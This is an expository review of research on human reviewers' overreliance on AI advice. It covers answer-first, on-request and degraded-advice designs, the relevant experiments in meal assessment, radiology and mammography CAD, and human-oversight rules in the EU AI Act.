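# Sequencing, withholding and degrading AI advice to keep human reviewers engaged

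## Why people stop checking accurate AI advice, and what designers propose

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person, the reviewer, makes the final decision. The reviewer may be a radiologist reading a scan, a recruiter sorting applications or a fact-checker judging a claim. Employers keep reviewers partly to catch the AI's mistakes. As the AI grows more accurate, there are fewer mistakes to catch, and reviewers tend to stop looking for them. Some designers therefore propose giving up some of the AI's speed or accuracy to get more effort from reviewers. They would make the reviewer answer before seeing the advice, show the advice on only some cases, or give worse advice than the system could. The usual measure of success is team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct.

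One such job is checking the work of a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a web browser on someone's behalf. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm do it. One task was to find out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets. The agent returned a figure with a written log of its steps and screenshots. The reviewer could accept the figure or find the ticket prices in the log and redo the sum. Participants complained that the log was long and repetitive, and ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. In a later study, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster, but their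 accuracy hardly changed, and they reported higher confidence in the agent when they missed an error. The samples were tiny and the agent was far from highly accurate, so the work mostly shows how laborious checking is, and does not establish how reviewers behave when the AI is nearly always right.

### The checking rule

A little arithmetic makes that second question clearer. Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of cases. When it is wrong, a check catches and corrects the error with probability *d*. The reviewer earns a reward *B* for a correct final decision, and each check costs *c* in time and effort. A reviewer who accepts everything can expect *pB* per case. Checking adds the reward from the errors caught, (1 − *p*)·*d*·*B*, and takes away *c*. A reviewer who weighs only these amounts will therefore check if

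(1 − *p*)·*d*·*B* > *c*.

If *d* = 0.7, *B* = 1 and *c* = 0.10, checking an AI that is right 80% of the time has an average benefit of 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.14. This exceeds *c*, so the reviewer checks, and team accuracy is 0.80 + 0.14 = 0.94. With an AI that is right 92% of the time, the average benefit is only 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056. The reviewer stops checking, and team accuracy falls to 0.92 even though the AI is more accurate.

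The reviewer is better off, because the payoff net of effort rises from 0.84 to 0.92 per case. The patient or customer bears the two-point loss in accuracy. With these numbers, the reviewer stops checking when the AI's accuracy reaches about 86%. The team's accuracy then drops from nearly 96% to the AI's own level.

Several researchers have published rules of this kind. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, applies a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics, in which people compare the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort. On that account an explanation of the AI's answer helps only if it makes checking cheaper, which may be why earlier explanations so often failed to help. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give the reviewer a slightly different choice, between accepting the AI's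 answer and solving the case alone. With a reward γ for a right decision, a penalty β for a wrong one and an effort cost λ, a rational person accepts the advice if

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ/(γ + β).

If γ + β = 1 and λ = 0.10, someone who would be right 90% of the time alone will still accept the answers of an AI that is right 81% of the time. This person knows both figures, so the choice involves no bias or misunderstanding. The accuracy they will give up approaches zero only as the effort becomes negligible or the stakes become very large.

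The checking rule assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a reviewer abandons 5% of the correct answers she checks, the benefit of checking the 92%-accurate AI falls from 0.056 to about 0.010, and more checking is hardly worthwhile, however little effort it takes.

It also assumes that reviewers know *p*. In practice they have to learn it by checking, so a reviewer who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates this with agents who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it with extra effort. Only verification reveals how good the answer was, while unchecked use leaves a less reliable and more favourable impression. When agents could also see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked, and this made the habit more attractive, a severity-weighted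 measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to about 0.51. Because the agents are simulated, the result shows that overreliance can reinforce itself in this way but gives little evidence of how often it does so in real offices.

### Four terms

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same definitions. Both definitions depend on how the case turned out, which can mislead. A reviewer who never checks an AI that is right 92% of the time over-relies in 8% of cases, even though this is her best choice by the checking rule. Biswas gives a similar example: if an AI is fully right with probability 0.8, half right with 0.1 and wrong with 0.1, and accepting its answers is the best policy, the expected overreliance score is still 0.15. *In Search of Verifiability*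 (2023) separates outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the reviewer defers to an AI that can be expected to do better than she would. Most experiments count outcomes, which alone can't distinguish a careless reviewer from one who has worked out that deferring is the best policy.

Effort crowd-out occurs when the presence or quality of AI advice causes a reviewer to check less. The worked example, where the reviewer goes from checking to not checking, is a pure case. Anchoring occurs when a number or answer seen earlier pulls a later judgment toward it, and it can affect people who work hard. Someone who has read the agent's figure for the aquarium passes may redo the whole sum and still settle too easily on a total near that figure. A remedy that restores effort may do nothing about anchoring, so it helps to know which problem a design is meant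 to treat.

### Order, withholding and degradation

The mildest proposal, an answer-first design, changes only the order of events, so that the reviewer must record a judgment before the AI's answer appears. The AI's advice therefore cannot anchor that judgment, and a disagreement between the two answers marks the case as worth a second look. The design takes extra time on every case, including the 92 in 100 where the AI is right. It also cannot force anyone to think, since a reviewer in a hurry can enter a guess and wait for the advice.

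Withholding goes further, because the reviewer gets no advice at all on some cases. With on-request advice, the answer stays hidden until the reviewer asks for it. A reviewer who always asks gets ordinary advice with an extra click, while one who seldom asks loses help that was mostly right. With selective withholding, the system decides which cases come with advice. Suppose a reviewer alone is right 75% of the time and accepts everything from the 92% accurate AI. Hiding the advice on a random fifth of cases then lowers team accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. To make up that loss, the reviewer would have to start checking about three quarters of the cases that still come with advice, with the same 70% chance of catching an error. A system that hid advice only where the AI was likely to be wrong would do much better, but its designers would need a good way to identify those cases.

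Degraded advice is less accurate or less precise than the system could give. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tried a version of this on recruiters, some of whom worked with a less accurate AI. In the worked example, replacing the 92% AI with the 80% one raises team accuracy by two points, to 94%, but only if the reviewer notices the drop and starts to check. Otherwise, team accuracy falls by twelve points, to 80%. About 86% of reviewers would have to start checking just to keep average accuracy at 92%, and checking would take them extra effort. An organisation can make errors more common without worsening the advice on real cases by planting errors, which are test items with known answers added to the queue for the reviewer to catch.

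An employer could also leave the advice unchanged and pay reviewers more for correct answers. In the checking rule, raising *B* above about 1.8 makes it worthwhile to check even the 92% AI, and team accuracy then reaches 0.976, well above anything degradation achieves. Holstein and colleagues tested a related idea on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for correctly solving a case alone reduced overreliance and improved team performance when it was offered only where the AI's confidence was low. When the bonus applied to every case, participants pursued it at the expense of accuracy. Bonuses can therefore increase effort where it is useful, but someone must still identify those cases, which is also the difficulty with selective withholding.

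### What a remedy has to beat

A remedy needs to be tested with three comparisons. Comparing the person and AI together with the person alone shows whether the AI contributes anything, and comparing them with the AI alone shows whether the person does. Comparing them with the same person given ordinary advice, at full quality and without delay, shows whether the remedy helps. If designers have degraded the advice, the AI-alone comparison should still use the system at its best, since the organisation could have used that version.

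The person working alone is the easiest baseline to beat. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time without help and the AI is right 92% of the time, a design that yields 85% looks like a success but is seven points worse than letting the AI decide. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern on average across 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The shortfall was larger in experiments where the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54), but where the person was stronger, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).

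Two tasks from one study in that collection show the difference, because the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On bird photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Under the checking rule, a reviewer can never do worse than the AI, but people judging the hotel reviews did, evidently because they overrode many of its right answers.

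Doctors using a stronger model produced a similar result. In a 2024 trial that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites, physicians with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic-reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. Designers working on that setting should worry at least as much about underreliance as overreliance, and it would be odd for them to start by hiding or degrading the advice.

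The 2024 meta-analysis has its own weaknesses, since the effects varied enormously between experiments and most of the AI systems were not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The shortfall reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a preprint that collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone. Leaving out outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. The direction agrees with the earlier work, but the exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching,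 screening and data extraction, and the human audits covered just 30 papers at each stage.

Neither synthesis establishes whether any remedy works, because both compare people using AI with people alone or AI alone. To measure the effect of a remedy, such as making people answer before they see the AI's advice, a study must compare it with giving the same people ordinary advice.

### Why a person still decides

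If the AI alone often does better, an organisation might let it decide every case, or use selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. There is also a more practical reason to keep people involved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users often changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working, so a more accurate agent would still need to ask them.

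Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (in the European Commission's consolidated text) will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or override the output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

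These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems put on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

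Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement because, in the checking rule, it can at most correct the reviewer's estimate of *p*. It doesn't change the effort a check takes or the reward for a correct decision. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law's focus on providers does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. It is also unclear how an inspector would establish that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a clear standard for "effective" oversight as a remaining challenge and compliance tests as likely to be complex.

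## Answering first, asking for advice, or waiting: the 2021 forcing experiment

Reviewers see the AI's answer later if they must first answer themselves, ask for advice or wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these three delays with advice that appeared at once. They called the delays "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for checklists, diagnostic time-outs and other devices that interrupt a doctor's quick judgment. They reasoned that people seldom weigh each AI suggestion separately. Instead, people settle on a general rule about when to follow the AI, and may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. A delay might give them time to form their own view before applying the rule.

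### The meal task

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten items, and the whole decision counted as correct only if they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Someone guessing would find the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get the whole decision right about 1% of the time.

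The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. In 75% of the meals, it correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which contained few. Participants could see which ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could catch the error by noticing food on the plate that was missing from the list.

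Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in a block was practice, and three of the other twelve came with wrong advice. The researchers recruited 260 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 199 of them. Most of those excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that were not on the plate. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and only the top performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus, so for nearly everyone the reward for a correct decision (the *B* of the checking rule) was close to zero.

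In one condition participants worked without any AI. In two comparison conditions the AI's suggestion appeared immediately, along with its list of recognised ingredients and the estimated carbohydrate saving and flavour match of four possible replacements. One of these two also displayed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. The forcing designs presented the same suggestion and explanation later:

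- Answer first: participants made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- Advice on request: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- Enforced wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

No condition offered immediate advice without an explanation, so the experiment measures what a delay adds to explained advice. That baseline differs slightly from the unexplained advice that many systems give.

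### Errors caught and right answers lost

The table gives results for picking the right ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues do not tabulate accuracy on the meals where the AI was right, so the last row is calculated from their other averages, given that the AI was right on nine meals and wrong on three.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
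| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, AI right (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

For meals where the AI's advice was wrong, seeing it immediately made people much less accurate. People working alone found the right ingredient in about half of those meals, while people who saw the advice with an explanation found it in one in twelve. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss. They reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, the result that later papers usually cite.

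However, forcing hardly changed team accuracy, which was 57%, compared with 56% with immediate advice. On the stricter measure of the whole decision, accuracy was 33% with forcing and 35% with immediate advice. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted fewer errors on wrong advice and better overall performance, but they reported that the data did not support the prediction about overall performance. The AI alone would have scored 75%, so an organisation free to automate the task would have got higher accuracy from the AI than from any version of the team.

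The derived row suggests that losses on meals with right advice offset most of the gain on meals with wrong advice. In a block of twelve meals, forcing led to about 0.6 more correct answers on the three with wrong advice and about 0.45 fewer on the nine with right advice. The loss is uncertain because it is calculated from rounded averages with standard errors of two points or more, and the true figure could easily be zero or twice as large. If the per-meal effects were real and stayed the same, forcing would leave team accuracy unchanged when the AI was right about 79% of the time. With the 92% accurate AI of the earlier worked example, it would lower team accuracy by about three points, because there would be so few errors to catch. Reviewers might well behave differently with a better AI, so 79% is not a finding, but the calculation shows why a fall in overreliance is not enough to recommend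 a design.

The experiment also can't show which of the three delays works best, or whether a 30-second wait does as much as recording an answer first. All the published figures for forcing pool the three delays, and the researchers found no significant differences among them. That is weak evidence that they work equally well, since each delay was tested on only about 44 blocks of meals.

### Who liked it, and who benefited

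Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings show this less clearly. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the forcing designs a little less (3.72 against 3.91) and were a little less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. They found the task equally difficult either way.

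The stronger support comes from correlations. Participants who did well on the meals with wrong advice tended to trust the system less, like it less and find the task harder. Effort may be unpleasant but useful. It may equally be that people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to think less of it, in which case low ratings are a sign of attention rather than a drawback of it.

The researchers also gave participants a four-item questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the whole decision from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that forcing gives the most help to people who already do best, and warned that it could widen the gap between reviewers.

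That conclusion needs some qualification, because the two halves gained about equally from forcing when the AI was wrong and the task was to pick the right ingredient. Accuracy rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoyed thinking and from 9% to 26% among those who didn't. Across all meals, neither half improved. The researchers also analysed each half separately, and finding a significant effect in one but not the other is poor evidence that the two differ. Oddly, the people who enjoyed thinking trusted immediate advice more than the forcing designs and preferred it, while the others rated the two about the same.

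In another experiment, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of violence risk (n = 373). The designs failed most clearly among people low in need for cognition, a pattern that fits the 2021 warning better than the 2021 ingredient data do.

### Later tests of order

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), the cleanest recent test of answering first, found the opposite of the intended effect. Online participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They had to predict whether each of 15 real second-year students would graduate or drop out, based on the student's grades, family background and fee payments. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and got 11 of the 15 right (73%). Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately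 and half had to answer first. Within each half, some also saw an explanation. This design separates the effect of order from the effect of explanations, which the 2021 experiment did not do.

Among the 298 people who finished, those who answered first were *more* likely to end up with the AI's wrong answer. Their odds of doing so were nearly 60% higher (an estimated effect of 0.46 on the log-odds scale). The effect appeared with and without explanations. Those who answered first also took longer to complete the whole study, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8. Final accuracy across the study was 73%, the same as the AI would have scored alone, while first answers were right 67% of the time.

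Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view, but their study gives no direct evidence of this. The result also calls for some caution because everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, the scenario was imaginary, and participants received a flat £3 regardless of performance. The choice was also binary, so a participant who misjudged a student alone in one of those four cases necessarily agreed with the AI and was counted as over-reliant. In the meal task, which used ten-item lists, the researchers could tell a person's own mistake from one copied from the AI.

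The type of error probably matters too. In the meal task, the evidence that the AI was wrong was visible in the photograph, so someone who had studied it first had a good chance of recognizing the mistake. Nobody can tell from a table of grades that a student will drop out. Answering first is a useful check only if the reviewer has some way to be right when the AI is wrong, and answer-first designs don't provide one.

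Other comparisons of the two orders are just as mixed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that answering first improved team performance in Green and Chen's large 2019 experiment, though the comparison was with a design that gave an explanation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites two studies in which answering first reduced overreliance and another in which it made no significant difference to accuracy. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Spillner and colleagues point out that some of the gains in performance may arise because answering first makes people agree with the AI more. If the AI is better than they are, team accuracy will rise even though overreliance has also risen. In a study that reports only accuracy, this would look as if the design had made people think.

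The AI's response to the recorded answer can also change the outcome. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants answered first and then read an explanation of why their choice was worse than the AI's. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw a conventional explanation. Based on earlier work, the researchers had expected less overreliance. They suspected that an argument against the person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first. Explanations tailored to a reviewer's first answer may therefore lead the reviewer to abandon a correct judgment.

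Answering first also gives limited protection against agreement among several advisers. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 crowd workers predict strangers' incomes, reoffending or romantic interest before they saw advice from AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. Small panels of AIs improved accuracy over a single one. But people over-relied on the panel when it largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. Everyone answered first, so the study did not test whether people would have done worse if they had seen the advice first. It does show that people will abandon a recorded answer for a wrong consensus. The consensus was also weaker evidence than it appeared, since the advisers were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases.

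The 2021 figures pool the 30-second wait with the other designs, so they don't isolate the effect of delay. A related study, *From Text to Trust* (2025), gave people analyses written by a language model to help them judge an AI's predictions, either one after another or all together. Neither presentation significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance compared with no analyses. Participants did not have to wait or commit to an answer between analyses, so this is only weak evidence that spreading information out does little unless people use the time.

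Several of these researchers recommend imposing the extra step only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving forcing for the small share of cases where it should change the final decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first answer only when confidence is low. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) made an early attempt at this by estimating how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a given case. It tested three ways of using the estimates, one of which adapted the workflow to them, and reported less over-trust, no increase in under-trust and better team performance.

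### A recorded answer to defend

Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's advice may find good advice harder to accept, because accepting it can mean changing an answer they have already committed to. Almog (2025) reports in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023) found people adopted an algorithm's feedback significantly more often if they received it before forming their own beliefs. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered first switched to the AI's answer in only 35% of disagreements.

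People are sometimes right to keep their first answer. The AI in that study was only six points more accurate than the participants' first answers, so when the two disagreed, either could easily have been correct. A study can show that people defend their answers even when doing so makes them less accurate only if the AI is much better than the participants and they know it.

Almog provides both. He recruited 220 Americans through Prolific, an online participant pool, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch if it differed. Almog told them all, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $7, plus a $5 bonus that depended only on whether their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear whether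 they had won the bonus.

The only difference between the two groups was that half the participants learned beforehand that the researcher would also use that call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The experiment did not vary the order of answer and advice, or whether people committed to an answer, so it can't show that answering first makes anyone stubborn.

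Expecting this review made people switch less often, by 4.5 percentage points from 44% of all rounds. Where the AI disagreed with them, switching fell by 6.9 points from 79%. Final accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. The reviewed group's first answers were no better or worse, and its members took no longer to decide whether to switch, so they had not simply put in more effort.

Almog estimates that people gave up advice that was 85% accurate for answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time. The calculation divides the loss in accuracy by the fall in switching to get the gap between the two: 2.7/4.5 = 0.6, and 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25. The 60-point gap is more reliable than the 25%, which assumes that the AI was as accurate on these images as on all the images. It was probably less accurate where people disagreed with it, and if so, the answers they kept were right even less than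 25% of the time. The estimate is rough, since the loss in accuracy and the fall in switching both have wide margins of error, but another calculation gives a similar gap. First answers were right about 47% of the time, the AI was right 85% of the time, and the two differed in 55% of rounds. The 38-point difference must come entirely from those rounds, so the AI was right about 69 points more often in them.

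In an exploratory breakdown, the effect came from non-white participants, while white participants did not respond to the review. The groups were small, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, then gave the task to 450 freelancers hired on the platform Upwork. All of them again answered first, and Almog offered some a second job at double pay based on scores from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, outside the control group, how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI. Making these switches visible reduced them from 30.5% to 26.2% of cases and lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switches were visible also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the specialist had been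 assured of their good track record made no difference.

Almog models this with a simple rule. As in the checking rule, *p* is the chance that the AI is right; *q* is the worker's own confidence in the recorded answer. If only accuracy counts, the worker should switch whenever *q* ≤ *p*. If each switch also costs *v* in the evaluator's eyes, measured in units of accuracy, the worker switches only when

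*q* ≤ *p* − *v*.

With *p* = 0.85 and *v* = 0.10, a worker will keep an answer she thinks has an 80% chance of being right. In the earlier acceptance rule, effort pushed people toward the AI, whereas *v* pushes them away from it. Making people answer first may weaken the effect of effort and strengthen the effect of *v*, and which matters more will depend on the workplace.

The penalty that workers feared was real. Almog rehired some of them to rate each other and based their pay on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. They marked a colleague down slightly more for three extra switches than for one wrong answer, which puts *v* at about a third. A worker who expected this penalty would keep almost any answer she thought more likely right than wrong.

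Answer-first designs are unusually exposed to this problem because they record when a reviewer switches to the AI's answer. Almog chose the order partly because it lets a researcher count exactly how often people take the advice, and lets participants know that someone can. An employer gets the same record and might reasonably want it to spot reviewers who accept everything. The Upwork results suggest judging reviewers on their final accuracy and keeping the count of switches out of their evaluations. Even workers whose switches stayed private finished about six percentage points below the AI's own 85% accuracy.

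## Radiologists who record a reading before they see the AI's

Most participants in the experiments on answering first had no training in the task. Radiologists read images for a living, so they have a better chance of being right when the AI is wrong. They may also be less willing to consider the AI's reading of a case they have just finished.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each image showed. An AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the image. The other eight made a provisional reading first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise their reading. Mars was considering both procedures for its own use. The researchers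 counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had reported it, and they deliberately chose many images on which the panel had disagreed.

| | AI alone | AI shown at once | Provisional reading first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | – | 71% | 65% |
| Real findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Absent findings reported | 6% | 8% | 9% |
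| Reported findings that were real | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | – | 189 s | 191 s |

A radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93% in the accuracy row, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. The share of reported findings that were real is therefore more informative, and the AI alone did clearly better on it than either group of radiologists. The two orders did not differ significantly on any measure of diagnostic performance.

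The best evidence of anchoring comes from the 60% threshold. Confidences of 58% and 62% carry nearly the same information, but only the higher one produces a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while those who read first reported 25% and 40%. The radiologists who read first changed very little after seeing the flags, so most of their 15-point rise must come from the X-rays. The rise was 13 points larger for those who saw the output immediately, which is a fair estimate of the triangle's effect. The effect was weak for findings that need immediate care, where the two groups agreed with a flag 67% and 65% of the time.

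Reading first removed most of the anchoring, but it also removed most of the AI's influence. The eight radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgments. They yielded to the AI in about 5% of their disagreements with it, far less often than participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment. Since the radiologists changed fewer than 1% of their judgments, their final accuracy must be within one percentage point of their provisional accuracy. Mars would therefore have gained almost nothing from showing them the AI's output. The researchers suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort, much like returning to an interrupted task.

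Whether that independence is worth having depends on how often the AI is right. On the findings experts are most likely to agree about, radiologists who saw the output at once were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who read first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. At face value, showing the output at once is better if the AI is right more than about two thirds of the time, and this AI was well above that. The differences are too small and uncertain to settle the choice, but the pattern is similar to that in the 2021 meal experiment, where forcing prevented some errors and lost some right answers.

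The radiologists could ask for a colleague's opinion on any finding, and those who had read first did so less often when they disagreed with the AI. When they had reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they asked in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group. The gap could be due to chance, because some radiologists never asked, but it suggests that people who have already committed to an answer may not treat a disagreement as a warning.

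They also liked the AI less. They called it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated its help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2. The measured times do not support the speed ratings.

With 19 people, the study is large enough to show a strong pattern such as the jump at the threshold, which rests on thousands of judgments and has an obvious explanation, but too small to detect a one-point difference in accuracy. Even for agreement with the AI, the researchers put their chance of detecting the expected effect at about 60%, and that was with a significance threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. The result on time is weaker still. The fastest radiologist averaged little more than a minute per image and the slowest more than six, and the published standard errors are consistent with a provisional reading adding well over a minute or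 saving as much. The safest conclusion is that the extra step did not obviously slow these radiologists down. The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, and they worked from a single image without the patient's history.

### Computer marks as a second reader

Breast screening in the United States had an answer-first rule decades earlier. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the Food and Drug Administration approved it for this use in 1998. Radiologists were supposed to use it as a "second reader", first reading the mammogram unaided, then displaying the marks and looking again at the marked areas. They could therefore add findings after seeing the marks, but were not supposed to dismiss a suspicious area just because CAD had left it unmarked.

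CAD spread quickly once the public insurer Medicare began to pay more for it in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, but the evidence was still in dispute. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a 2008 report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, contrasted two American studies. Joshua Fenton's team had found in 2007 that CAD did not improve diagnostic accuracy at the clinics that used it. Gromet's team found that it helped a single reader catch more cancers, with only a small rise in the number of women recalled for more tests.

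*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared far more readings: 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without, by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. They correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings either way. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so inexperience with it does not explain them.

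The 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Sensitivity could not fall if they read as carefully as before and used the marks only to add suspicions. So if the drop is real, they either skipped the unaided reading, read less carefully because they knew they would see the marks, or dropped suspicions that the software had not marked. The last two could happen even when radiologists follow the prescribed order. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it. They also advise caution about their own result, since it comes from a subgroup and the same radiologists used CAD at some clinics and not at others. Their data compare readings with and without CAD, so they don't show how many radiologists followed the second-reader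 rule.

Some of the evidence was positive. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 test on 120 difficult cases, 19 radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings with CAD and 32% without it. But CAD also raised the share of healthy women they recalled from 17% to 24%. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, found that one reader with CAD roughly matched two readers without it. Two readers usually catch more small cancers than one, so this is reasonable evidence that the software can help, although the trial did not include a single reader without CAD.

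The number of false marks largely explains why a benefit in tests might disappear in ordinary clinics. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised detection by a fifth, which they call the most optimistic view, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, a radiologist would have to examine and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Under the checking rule, each mark is so unlikely to matter that even a few seconds of attention may not be worthwhile. American insurers and patients were paying over $400 million a year for the software when the 2015 study appeared.

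### An alert on scans called normal

Mammography AI has improved greatly since then. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluates Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54% of cancers, including those found up to 39 months later, compared with 44% for the first human reader, but it wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. A system this accurate can withhold its reading on most scans and show it only when it differs strongly from the radiologist's.

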